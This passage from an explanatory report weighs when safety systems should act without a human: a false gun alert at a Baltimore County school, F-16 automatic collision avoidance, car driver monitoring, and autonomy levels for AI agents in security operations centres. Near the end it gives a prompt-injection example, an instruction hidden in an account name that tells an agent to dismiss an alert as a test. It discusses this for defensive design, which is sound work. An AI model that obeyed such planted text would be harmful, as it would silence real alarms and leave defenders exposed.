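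The calculation leaves out cancelled operations and closed shops, which would strengthen the case for waiting. It also leaves out attacks as bad as the one on the HSE, which had to switch off all its computer systems. Preventing one such attack would justify many hours of repairing wrongly disabled computers. This is a good reason to keep blocking turned on, but not to install every new rule everywhere at once.

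Staged release could also help to supply the missing number. When a new rule reaches the computers that had to wait, it will find some of the infections they picked up in those four hours. An organisation can count these to estimate how many infections the delay allows.

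## Gun detection in a Baltimore County school: human checks before police are sent

Companies that sell gun-detection software to schools have people check alarms before police are sent, because a false alarm can lead to a student being held at gunpoint. That harm can't be reversed the way a technician can repair a computer that antivirus software has wrongly disabled. At Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025, camera software mistook a teenager's crisps for a weapon. Three officials recognised the mistake within about two minutes, but armed police still arrived 17 minutes after the officials had cancelled the alert and held the teenager at gunpoint.

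### How an alert should reach the police

Kenwood uses Gun Detect, a program from the Virginia company Omnilert that searches images from ordinary security cameras for objects resembling firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that the software estimates how likely a threat is, and that Omnilert's monitoring staff review every alert above a set threshold. They forward the alerts they find credible to the school system. The county had the software running in all 165 of its schools by spring 2024. *Maryland School District to Deploy Omnilert AI Active Shooter Solution* (Campus Security Today, 2023) called the deployment the largest of its kind in the country.

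Trained staff in the district's safety department then do a second review. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), they either validate the alert and notify the police, or cancel it, in which case nobody takes further action. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only to keep them informed.

As the district describes it, this is an "ask first" system with two human checks. The description does not cover alerts that nobody answers. It also omits a setting that the students' lawyers describe in their complaint. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* (2026), they say the district had set the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's staff approved an alert. People who could send officers would therefore receive the picture before the district's reviewers had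 reached a decision.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

Taki Allen, then 16, was eating Doritos outside the school while he and three friends waited for a lift home from football practice. Shortly before 7:04 p.m., the software flagged the object in his hand, with 90% confidence according to the complaint.

An Omnilert reviewer then looked at the image and passed it on within seconds, along with a short video and the camera's location. A company spokesman told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that the lighting, the bag's colours and the way Allen held it made it look like a gun, even to most people who knew it wasn't one. Police later showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of crisps.

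The alert went out at 7:04 to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the county police department. This count comes from a November 2025 report by Maryland's Inspector General for Education, as described in The Banner. Between 7:05 and 7:06, the district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police sergeant reviewed and cancelled the alert. According to the complaint, the system sent a cancellation notice to everyone who had received the alert.

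At 7:17 the principal contacted the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. According to the complaint, the principal sent him a screenshot from the original alert. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct. The complaint says officers were on their way by 7:21. The first arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

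At least six police cars came, according to the complaint. Officers, many with guns drawn, ordered the four students to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. The officers found only a crisp bag, which Allen had put in his pocket after finishing the crisps.

### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

The principal told state investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after the police had cleared the school grounds. She had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators concluded that someone zooming in on a phone could miss the cancellation text. The principal had also tried to contact the safety staff, but The Banner's account is unclear on whether she did so before calling the officer.

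Cancelling an alert notified people but did not stop them from opening or forwarding the picture, and a screenshot of it did not show that three officials had already rejected it. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* quotes Omnilert as saying that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Omnilert could help ensure this by stamping "canceled" across the image and video as soon as a reviewer cancels the alert. The principal reportedly took her screenshot more than ten minutes after the cancellation, so the copy that reached the resource officer and the precinct would have shown the stamp.

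The rules were also unclear to the people who had to follow them. A district spokeswoman first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer, then said that administrators were expected to go to the central safety office. Investigators heard that principals had been trained in person before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody produced attendance records.

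One of the students' lawyers describes the principal's call as overriding the cancellation, but the principal says she did not know there had been one. *Omnilert*, a case summary by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, recommends that designated reviewers agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This requirement would restrain a principal who disagreed with the reviewers, but it would not help if she had missed their message.

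The police could also have caught the error. Ten people in the department had received the alert and one had helped to cancel it, but the officers in the cars apparently knew nothing of this. The Lawyers' Committee proposes that cancellations appear automatically in the dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. A dispatcher can check the status only if she knows that the call began with an alert, and she would have no reason to look if a police officer phoned in a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

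The Inspector General recommended that the district reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees the same screen, and hold training twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and retrained all its administrators that November. Training is the weakest of the three, because a principal may have to remember it months later, on an evening when she believes there is a gun at her school.

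Sending alerts only to security staff is more reliable, and Charles County, also in Maryland, does this with the same software. Its safety director, Jason Stoddard, told The Banner, "Principals are not security experts." His team reviews each alert first, then usually sends the principal a picture to identify the student. The principal therefore does not have to judge on her phone whether an object is a gun. Baltimore County's spokeswoman said she could not compare the two procedures, but noted that her district is much larger. A larger district may need more reviewers, but its size does not justify sending principals unreviewed alerts.

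The failure at Kenwood was almost the reverse of the one at Target, where alarms reached people who did nothing. Calling more people is a sensible fallback when an alarm goes unanswered, but each extra person may act on old information. No account suggests that anyone involved at Kenwood was tired, but the principal was reading a message late, outside school hours, as an analyst woken at home would be. Anyone who joins late needs to see the alarm's current status before the original evidence.

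### How often the software is wrong

The Inspector General reported that Omnilert's monitoring service filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged in Baltimore County. The report also found that fewer than 1% of the alerts the service forwarded between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police. So for every 10,000 objects the software flagged, the district received about 400 alerts, and fewer than four required notifying the police.

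The students' complaint presents the second figure as a false positive rate of more than 99%, and The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* attributes that rate to the Inspector General. Matthews points out that the Inspector General's finding was narrower. Some of the alerts involved replica weapons or other objects worth a closer look, so the software was not simply wrong each time. For deciding whether to send police, however, the relevant number is how many alerts needed a police response.

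If the 90% score at Kenwood meant a nine-in-ten chance of a real gun, and most forwarded alerts had similar scores, far more than the 1% in these figures should have needed police. Either Kenwood's score was unusually high or the software's percentages are not the probability that a gun is present. Omnilert could settle this by publishing how often alerts with each score involved a real gun.

One of the students' lawyers told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. If he was counting forwarded alerts and they are spread evenly, each school gets a false alert about every two weeks, and a principal would wait almost four years on average for an alert that needed police. In that time she could easily learn to ignore alerts, and she would have little practice handling a real one.

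Charles County reports no false positives, but Stoddard describes contacting parents when students were playing with toy weapons. He presumably counts a toy gun as a correct detection. Two districts with the same software and similar alerts could therefore report very different error rates.

Walk-through scanners produce even more false alarms, but the consequences are milder, usually a look inside a bag. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports that scanners from another company, Evolv, check 14,000 entries each morning at 27 high schools in the city of Baltimore. About 30% of entries, or 4,200 a day, trigger an alert, nearly all of them for things like laptops and drink cans. The scanners found no weapons in the previous school year. A city schools official suggested that the scanners were deterring students from bringing weapons, but they may also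 have missed some, or there may have been few to find.

#### Mistakes that human reviewers pass on

A few weeks after the false alarm at Kenwood, police also searched Parkville High School following an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to WMAR-2 News' *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school*. Staff had to move students during the search. Under the district's procedure, police should come only if its reviewers have validated the alert, so this time the reviewers themselves may have made the mistake.

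In December 2025, a Florida school reportedly went into lockdown after software flagged a clarinet and human reviewers forwarded the alert. If so, those reviewers misjudged the alert, whereas the district's reviewers at Kenwood judged correctly but their decision had too little effect.

The founder of VOLT AI, another vendor, has said he does not believe an incident like Kenwood's would happen with his product. In The Banner's *AI-powered weapons detection system coming to county schools*, he explains that a person determines that the threat is real before the alert goes to the school or straight to an emergency dispatch centre. But Omnilert's reviewer had also approved the Kenwood image. The district's staff caught the mistake in a second review, which an alert sent straight to dispatchers would skip.

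#### Guns that the software misses

Human reviewers check only what the software flags, so they cannot catch a gun it misses. In January 2025 a 17-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. In May 2026 an injured student sued Omnilert and the company that installed its system. Matthews reports that, according to the lawsuit, the software was running but did not identify the handgun before the first shots. The student also argues that Omnilert did not adequately explain how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit detection. No court has established these claims.

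The Inspector General's percentages cover only objects that the software flagged, so they cannot be used to estimate how many guns it misses. In its statement on the Kenwood lawsuit, Omnilert calls missing a real gun the worst possible outcome and says it sends anything that could be a firearm for review, but it gives no rate for missed guns or false alarms. In an earlier press release, Omnilert invited people to test the software with a webcam and a toy gun, but that test reveals little about how well the software detects a handgun at the far end of a dim car park. A district could learn more by having someone carry a replica past its own cameras at different distances and times of day, while the school is empty and the police know about the test.

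#### The dispute over bias

Allen and his friends are Black, and his grandfather believes that race played a part. The Inspector General found no evidence of bias in the software, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*. The Banner explains that the software analyses a moving object and does not use the person's race or gender. A program can ignore race and still make more mistakes with some people than others, for example if an object is harder to recognise against darker skin in poor light. Comparing false alarms across groups of students would test this. The grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which cannot be determined from findings about the software.

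### Why armed police are different from a disconnected laptop

If Defender isolates the wrong laptop, staff can reconnect it and most of the harm ends. But the harm to Allen lasted longer. He was in therapy a month after the police stopped him, and he avoided the benches where he had been sitting. Omnilert told TMZ that it was truly sorry for the students' fear (TMZ: *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up*, 2026).

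Sending police also differs from isolating a laptop because a person can react. A frightened teenager might run, or reach into his pocket to show that he has only a crisp packet, and either could make officers more likely to shoot. The New Republic reports that one officer thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem". Three of the four students had not been holding the bag, but the complaint says officers handcuffed and searched them too.

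Officers also depend on descriptions relayed by other people. At Kenwood, the first alert was an image that might show a gun, but officers received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, with no mention of the earlier doubt. The police department said its officers responded appropriately to the information they were given. The complaint alleges that they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If both statements are true, the officers relied on the description when they could have checked it against the picture.

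Police are also hard to call back once they have been sent. The Inspector General warned that the school system loses control over the alert once the police are involved. Someone then has to reach the officers by radio and convince them that there is no gun.

The case for sending police automatically is that people can die while a human reviews an alert, and a death cannot be undone either. The review at Kenwood took about two minutes, and the first officer arrived two minutes after the dispatch time given in the complaint. If the gun had been real, an automatic call might have brought police at about 7:06 instead of 7:08.

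But fewer than one in 100 forwarded alerts needed police. If the lawyer's figure of 12 a day is right, automatic dispatch would send armed officers to about a dozen false alarms a day in one county. Some would involve students holding replica guns, who may be in the most danger when police arrive expecting a real one. Officers would probably also stop taking the calls seriously. One officer at Kenwood reportedly swore about "Omnilerts", and the plural suggests that this alert was not the first. A district can gain time more safely by always having a trained reviewer ready.

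### Steps that need not wait for a review

Several smaller steps could happen as soon as the software raises an alarm, but even these can do harm.

| Step | Harm if there is no gun | How far staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Save the video | An innocent student stays on file as a possible gunman | Fully, if someone deletes it |
| Alert trained reviewers | They spend time on it and may grow careless | Nothing to undo |
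| Alert other staff | Someone may act before or after the review | Only if the correction reaches all of them |
| Lock outer doors | People outside cannot get in | Quickly, but too late for anyone already hurt |
| Lock down the whole school | Students are frightened and lessons stop | Lessons can resume, but the fear may last |
| Send armed police | Injury, death or lasting fear | Not at all once officers confront someone |

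Saving the video is the easiest step to justify, provided the district limits who can see it and deletes it if the alert is canceled. Reviewers also need the alert immediately, because every other decision depends on them.

Alerting other staff led to the armed response at Kenwood, though it looks just as harmless. Baltimore County treated it that way by sending principals alerts for awareness only. A district should limit automatic alerts to people with a specific task to carry out.

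Whether to lock the doors depends on where the camera is. If it shows a gun outside, locking the outer doors may keep an attacker out, but if Allen had really been armed, it would also have shut his friends outside with him. If the gun is inside, a locked entrance could delay the police. Doors that lock automatically should still open from the inside, and someone watching the camera should be able to let people in. A lockdown of the whole school frightens hundreds of children, so it should normally wait for a reviewer.

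A human should always decide whether to send armed officers, even where no law requires it. The district therefore needs a rule for nights when its reviewers are asleep or away. If nobody answers within a minute, the system could call a second reviewer, and after another minute an emergency dispatcher, since dispatchers work at all hours. The dispatcher should get the picture, the alert's current status and a clear warning that nobody at the school has confirmed a gun. She could then decide what to send and tell the officers that the gun is unconfirmed.

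## Fighter jets and cars that take over from an unresponsive human

The best-documented machines that act because a human does not respond are some fighter jets and cars, rather than security systems. F-16 jets have software that pulls them up at the last moment when they can still avoid hitting the ground. Some cars brake to a stop when the driver ignores repeated prompts. Security software could likewise be designed to act at the last moment when action would still work, or when its operator does not answer prompts.

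### Why preventing the crash comes last

Pilots sometimes fly working F-16s into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have lost consciousness. Air Force Magazine attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* counts 34 of these crashes, with 24 deaths, in the US Air Force between 1992 and 2004.

Engineers first tried to warn pilots. According to Air Force Magazine, the F-16 had six different warning systems before it got a system that takes over automatically, and the accident rate per flight hour had not changed. A warning can't help a pilot who is unable to react. The warnings also came too early for pilots who were alert, which annoyed them, so they ignored the systems or switched them off, much as security analysts do with detection rules that raise too many false alarms.

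In September 2014 the US Air Force began equipping its F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which flies the recovery itself. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists its three requirements in order of priority:

- **Do no harm.** The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot, or create a dangerous situation.
- **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, fight, attack ground targets and keep close formation, and must activate only when a ground collision would otherwise occur.
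- **Prevent collisions.** It must steer the aircraft away from the ground automatically.

Preventing the crash comes last because it depends on pilots leaving the system on. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks avoiding even a needless warning above recovering the aircraft. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an introduction for people building open-source versions, explains that pilots turn off a system that constantly interferes, and then get no benefit from it.

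Suppose one system could prevent nine in ten crashes, but pilots switch it off half the time. Another acts later and could prevent only eight in ten, but pilots always leave it on. The first would prevent 45% of crashes and the second 80%.

Needless action can also be dangerous. According to Air Force Magazine, an automatic pull-up could cause a collision with another aircraft, and the VAIL Project adds that repeated pull-ups could distract or disorient a pilot. The order of priorities also determines what happens when the data are poor. According to the VAIL Project, a system that cannot verify its orientation sensors' readings switches itself off, because it might otherwise pull the aircraft into the ground.

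### The last moment at which a pull-up works

Auto GCAS continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with an onboard terrain map. When the recovery path is about to meet the ground, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It then returns control to the pilot. A simpler trigger based on minimum altitude might activate too late for the jet to recover from a fast, steep dive.

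The available reaction time is the time left before it is too late to start a recovery. It is shorter than the time to impact because the jet loses height while it pulls up. Suppose a jet is at 4,000 feet, falling at 1,000 feet per second, and needs 3,000 feet to pull out. It would hit the ground in four seconds, but its available reaction time is one second.

To find out how late the system could act, Air Force researchers had pilots fly towards the ground at many dive and bank angles. Air Force Magazine reports that the pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds from impact. The researchers therefore set the system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024)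 also use 1.5 seconds as a limit on reaction time. They write that military flight testers accept less than that only with a trusted automatic recovery system.

An attentive pilot will therefore almost always have pulled up before the software acts. A pilot who hasn't is either unaware of the danger or unable to respond. The same pull-up works in both cases, so the software doesn't have to distinguish between them. Nor does it have to measure the pilot's eyes or heartbeat, as the triggers that researchers have tried in laboratories do. Pete Mapes, an Air Force physician whose review helped to revive the programme, told Shapiro that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft happened because the pilot reacted too slowly or was incapacitated.

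An alternative, the Pilot-Activated Recovery System, does depend on the pilot's condition. *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (The Aviationist, 2016) explains that it helps pilots who realise they are disoriented and can still switch it on. Similarly, a tired analyst who has to ask for help must first realise they need it, and Miller found that tired people often don't know how badly they are performing.

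A harder pull-up uses less height, so the software can wait longer before starting one. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) reports a consensus that a recovery should be "timely and aggressive" for this reason. The software must act earlier in light civilian aircraft, because their autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. Based on limited flight tests, LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable to act with 4 to 10 seconds left when a civilian pilot is unaware and disoriented.

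#### Whether the pilot can overrule the software

Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, so an early test version let them override the automatic recovery at any time. Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer quoted by the Dutch aerospace research centre NLR, said a 0.3-second override in testing made the jet lose hundreds of feet more altitude. The team concluded that a total override would reduce the protection.

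Accounts differ on how much control the pilot keeps with the version of the F-16's collision avoidance system in service. Kamlet (2016), in *NASA collision avoidance system saves unconscious F-16 Pilot*, writes that it locks the pilot's controls during the recovery. Air Force Magazine reports that the pilot can disable the system, or pull harder than 5 g to recover sooner, as the first pilot it saved did, pulling 7 g. Both could be right if the software accepts a pull that speeds up the recovery but blocks one that would undo it.

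Before it takes over, the system shows converging arrows on the pilot's display and sounds a warning. The pilot has to respond by changing course, because the software responds only to the aircraft's course and pressing a button to acknowledge the warning would have no effect. At Target, by contrast, staff in Bangalore could pass an alert to Minneapolis without anyone dealing with the intruder.

### A student unconscious at supersonic speed

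On 5 May 2016, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a student pilot from an allied country was practising air combat in an F-16 against his instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan. A turn of more than 8 g drained the blood from the student's brain, and he lost consciousness. His jet rolled partly upside down and dived with its engine at full power, reaching 1.12 times the speed of sound.

O'Sullivan called "recover" over the radio and got no answer. He tried to follow, but the student's jet drew away until he lost sight of it. As he made his third and last call, Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and pulled it up. Shapiro estimates that the student would otherwise have died in less than four seconds. The student woke during the recovery, pulled back the throttle and later landed safely.

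The jet recovered about 3,000 feet above the ground, higher than usual. Kamlet explains that the software allowed more height because it had assumed the engine would stay at full power and the pilot would stay unconscious.

Radio calls can be enough to wake a pilot if there is more time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese pilot who lost consciousness in December 2025, in an F-16 without Auto GCAS. The jet fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before his wingman's repeated calls woke him. O'Sullivan, by contrast, knew his student could not wake in time to pull out.

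### The record and the known limits

JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system* reports the manufacturer's latest count of at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by the system. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed the system, estimates in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* that it can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 ground collisions.

The VAIL Project claims that the F-16 has had no accidents of this kind in the more than eight years since the system was installed. At the 1992–2004 rate, the US Air Force would have had about 21 in eight years. The claim must refer to jets that have the system, since two F-16 pilots died in such crashes in late 2014, when installation had just begun. The comparison is rough because the number of jets and the amount of flying have also changed. This is still far better evidence than Microsoft has published for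 Defender, because a crash is hard to overlook and the Air Force has decades of earlier crashes to compare with.

Before the system entered service, it performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those tests were typical of real emergencies, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 560 attempts. LeClair and colleagues suggest a limit of one failure in 1,000 for civilian aircraft. Demonstrating that with the same confidence would take about 3,000 pull-ups without a failure, which is partly why they recommend simulating very large numbers of flights.

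The known failures mostly involve missing data or faulty equipment. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto GCAS would not work if the jet's mission computer broke down, because it depends on that computer's data. Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that a computer failure could have caused the crash of an F-16 that disappeared off Taiwan in January 2026. That jet did not have Auto GCAS, which might not have saved it anyway. Taiwan plans to have the system on all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028.

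In 2016 the US Air Force's test squadron was still testing fixes to problems found in service. LeClair and colleagues also found critical deficiencies in experimental software they flew for 61 hours in a light aircraft. Neither source suggests that the F-16's system has caused a crash, but software that takes over the controls could cause one.

#### Crashes that a safety system causes

LeClair and colleagues distinguish a nuisance activation, which comes earlier than necessary but for predictable reasons, from an erroneous one, which comes from an error such as a mistake in the terrain map. The pilot doesn't need to act to stay safe during a nuisance activation, but an erroneous one can create a danger of collision where there was none. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty sensor readings and contributed to two fatal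 crashes.

A risk ratio measures whether a system helps overall. It is the number of collisions with the system on board divided by the number that would happen without it. The first number includes collisions the system was never designed to prevent, those it tries and fails to prevent, and those it causes. Suppose there would be 100 collisions without the system. If 10 are beyond its design, 5 recoveries fail and the system causes 2 collisions, the ratio is 17/100, or 0.17. Any ratio below 1 is an improvement.

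This calculation counts all crashes equally, but LeClair and colleagues propose stricter limits on dangers the system creates than on its failures to work. It would be allowed to fail to perform its function up to once in 1,000 flight hours, but to create a danger of collision at most once in 10,000 hours near airports and once in 100,000 hours in cruise. An erroneous activation may kill someone who was safe, whereas a failed rescue leaves a pilot in existing danger.

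They also warn that their tolerance for failure applies only to systems that step in when a catastrophe is already likely. Software that shuts down a server because of a suspicious login usually acts long before that point, so its designer cannot excuse wrong shutdowns by saying the server was about to be lost anyway.

### Cars that stop when the driver does not answer

Deciding when to act is harder for a car's software, because a sleepy driver may stay in lane for several kilometres before anything goes wrong. Carmakers therefore design cars to respond in stages. The car first warns the driver that she seems drowsy. If she is using assisted steering and stops responding, it prompts her with increasing urgency, and some cars then switch on their hazard lights and brake to a controlled stop.

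In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2021/1341 has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars since July 2024. The system must work above 70 km/h and warn a driver whose sleepiness reaches level 8 on the nine-level Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, where people are sleepy and need some effort to stay awake. Many cars estimate sleepiness from how the driver steers, without measuring the driver's body.

The required sensitivity is only 40% on average, so a car can pass the test and still fail to warn most drivers who reach level 8. A higher minimum would probably have led to more false warnings, which drivers would learn to ignore. A sensitivity of 40% is useful for an extra reminder to take a break, but it would be far too low if the car relied on the drowsiness estimate to decide when to stop.

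The later stages depend on whether the driver responds. UN Regulation 79, which covers steering equipment, sets time limits for common lane-keeping systems that require the driver to hold the wheel. If the driver lets go, the car must show a warning within 15 seconds and add a sound within 30. If the driver still does not take the wheel, the system must switch off within 30 seconds of the sound starting and give a different emergency sound. The whole sequence can take up to a minute, in which a car at 110 km/h travels about 1.8 kilometres.

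Switching off is a poor fallback if the driver is unconscious, because nobody is then steering the car. Regulation 79 now also permits a "risk mitigation function", which can steer for a limited time to bring the car to a safe stop when the driver becomes unresponsive. Carmakers can choose whether to include it.

There is much less evidence for cars than for the F-16, and there seems to be no public count of drivers saved or of cars that stopped even though the driver was awake. The prompts have a known weakness, since a hand resting on the wheel may satisfy a sensor even if the driver is not watching the road. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States after the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, concluded that the controls on Tesla's assisted steering might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy included more alerts.

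Driver assistance systems can brake when nothing is in the way. In 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation into Teslas that braked unexpectedly while driver assistance was on, after 354 complaints in nine months. Those cars weren't braking because a driver had stopped responding, so the complaints don't show how often that kind of emergency stop is a mistake. Stopping wrongly on a motorway could cause a rear-end crash, so the car should go through all its prompts before stopping and pull over to the side if it can.

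### Comparing the two triggers

The last-moment trigger leaves the human in control for as long as possible and works no matter why she isn't responding. But it requires an accurate prediction of when action will become too late, because with an error of one second, the F-16 may hit the ground.

A car that takes over only after the driver fails to answer a prompt doesn't need such a prediction. It needs a way to get the driver's attention, a timer, and a safe action to take when time runs out. However, it may wait too long when danger is close, or stop when there was no danger. The prompt also tests only whether the driver responds, not whether she understands the situation.

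Many cars give an unresponsive driver a series of prompts before taking over, but their automatic emergency braking acts without waiting for those prompts when a collision is close. A security system can likewise use a timer for slow threats and act immediately when files are being encrypted.

### Why an attack is harder than the ground

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes many collision avoidance systems as supervisors that let the pilot fly without interruption while it is safe and step in when it is not. This model is attractive for a SOC because it would let the night analyst make every decision she had time to make. But it works on an F-16 partly because the terrain is mapped and does not move.

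#### Attackers adapt

An intruder can study the trigger and stay just below it. If software disconnected a computer only when it began to encrypt files, an intruder could copy data without encrypting anything. He could also set off the trigger on purpose, as Enriquez did with Defender.

It would be dangerous for a security system to do nothing when its data are poor, as the F-16 does. Navigation sensors usually fail by accident, but attackers often disable security software, as they tried to do at the medical research lab that Microsoft described. The system should therefore treat losing contact with a computer's security software as an alarm. It could call a second person at once and tighten access to that computer, rather than go into standby.

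Attackers are also still there after the system intervenes. An F-16 pilot can safely take back the controls once the jet is climbing, but a contained account is safe to release only after someone has found out how the intruder got in.

#### The point of no return is seldom known

In principle, the distributor could calculate an available reaction time for its laptop by subtracting the time needed to cut the laptop off from the time left until the intruder reaches a server. At QNET, Defender took 26 seconds to start and complete isolation after it had decided to act. At that speed, if the intruder were going to reach a server at 4:29:00, the software could wait until 4:28:34 to act.

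Nobody at the distributor knows that the intruder will move at 4:29. Software that waited 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average, would be too late for every faster intruder. Software that allowed for the fastest, who took 27 seconds, would have about one second to decide, compared with the 102 seconds Defender needed at QNET. It would have to act on much weaker evidence and would disconnect many more harmless laptops.

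The point of no return can also arrive gradually. At the HSE, each delay made containment more disruptive, whereas an F-16 pilot who recovers with half a second left usually loses nothing by waiting.

Faster containment would still help, just as a harder pull-up lets the F-16 wait longer before taking over. Software that can disconnect a laptop in two seconds instead of 26 has 24 more seconds to collect evidence or get an answer from the analyst.

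#### A safe manoeuvre may not exist

Fighter jets are powerful enough to escape almost any dive by climbing with level wings. Larger and slower aircraft cannot always climb over a mountain, so the VAIL Project describes controllers that select a climb straight ahead, to the left or to the right. Avoiding other aircraft is even harder. Air Force Magazine reports that the F-16's separate system for this had nine manoeuvres, and the two aircraft had to coordinate theirs by radio.

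Disconnecting an office laptop is the closest SOC equivalent to the F-16's pull-up, because it works against many attacks and is easy to reverse. But disconnecting a domain controller or the computer that runs the distributor's cold stores may cause the damage it is meant to prevent, and no timer or sensor can remove that risk.

The company has to prepare the safe manoeuvre beforehand. It could give each cold store a local controller that keeps the temperature steady without the network, and test it by unplugging the connection during working hours. The software could then disconnect the main computer when an alarm goes unanswered, and the food would stay cold while somebody wakes the duty manager.

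## Rules for when an AI security agent acts and when it asks

The software at the cold stores can follow a simple rule because the company has prepared one safe action for it. An AI agent chooses its own steps, so the company needs a more general way to decide which steps the agent may take before anyone answers. That decision should depend on how likely the attack is, how much harm a mistake would do, and how well the person on duty can judge the evidence.

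### What AI agents do in a SOC

Most of these agents combine access to other software with a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to answer questions and write. At the distributor, an agent could retrieve the laptop alarm's details, look up what the clerk normally does, run the suspicious program in a sealed test environment and compare the results with reports of known attacks. It would then write a summary for the analyst. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes agents that investigate alarms this way, and systems in which several specialised agents share triage. If the company also gave the agent control of its security tools, the agent could disconnect the laptop.

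The best field evidence on how analysts use language models is a study by Singh and colleagues, summarised in the survey, in which 45 analysts at one organisation sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31% of the queries were about understanding or writing computer commands, and 22% were about writing or editing text. The analysts mostly used the model to make sense of evidence and did not let it make high-stakes decisions. GPT-4 is much weaker than current models, so the study is weak evidence of what agents could do now.

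Language models also bring two risks that matter less with older detection software. They can hallucinate, or invent plausible details, such as a login that never happened. They are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read. For example, an intruder could put an instruction to dismiss the alert as a test in an account name, and an agent that read the name in a log might follow it. A careful analyst may notice the error if the agent can only write summaries, but the error takes effect at once if the agent can close alerts or disconnect computers.

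### Five levels of autonomy

*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scale for how much an AI system may do, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the AI does | What the analyst does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Reads the logs and responds by hand |
| 1 | Ranks alerts and suggests actions | Decides on every action |
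| 2 | Prepares a response and starts the routine parts | Approves critical steps, such as isolating an important server |
| 3 | Contains ordinary threats by itself | Supervises, and handles cases that are new or uncertain |
| 4 | Runs the whole response, including recovery | Audits decisions and sets policy |

Level 2 is close to "ask first", and level 3 is close to "act, then report". No level on the scale matches "act unless stopped". At level 2 the software waits for explicit approval, and Mohsin and colleagues set no limit on how long it should wait.

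They choose the level with a formula in which every quantity runs from 0 to 1:

autonomy = 1 − (w₁ × complexity + w₂ × risk) × (1 − trust)

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much complexity and risk affect autonomy. Trust depends on how well the AI explains itself, how it has performed before and how uncertain it is. Suppose both weights are 0.5, and a task has a complexity of 0.4 and a risk of 0.8. With trust at 0.5, autonomy is 0.7, which is level 3. If trust rises to 0.9, autonomy rises to 0.94, which is level 4.

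The formula is flawed because it sets autonomy to 1 whenever trust reaches 1, however risky the task. A system with a perfect record could then shut down a hospital's network without asking, although even a very small chance of error might be too high there.

Mohsin and colleagues' formula also has no term for the analyst's condition, so it gives the same result for six rested analysts at 2 p.m. as for one analyst at 4 a.m. on her third night shift. Yet they write that autonomy should shift towards the AI as analysts' workload increases, and that people should recognise their own fatigue.

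Mohsin and colleagues tested the scheme with CyberAlly, an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT models, in wargames at a simulated port. Teams of four attackers and ten defenders fought over the port's depth sensors, its driverless trains and a conveyor belt that loaded iron ore. CyberAlly worked mostly at level 2, with more freedom for low-risk tasks once the defenders trusted it. The researchers report that the average response time fell from 8 hours to 90 minutes and the share of false positives from 70% to 35%.

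The paper describes no comparison group that faced the same attacks without the assistant, so some of the improvement may have come from practice or from easier attacks. The defenders also knew an attack was coming, unlike an analyst on a quiet night. They sometimes had to reverse blocks that CyberAlly had applied unintentionally, but the paper doesn't report how many. The wargames suggest that people can work well with a level 2 assistant, but they don't show which level suits a tired analyst.

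### Missing evidence and faster attacks

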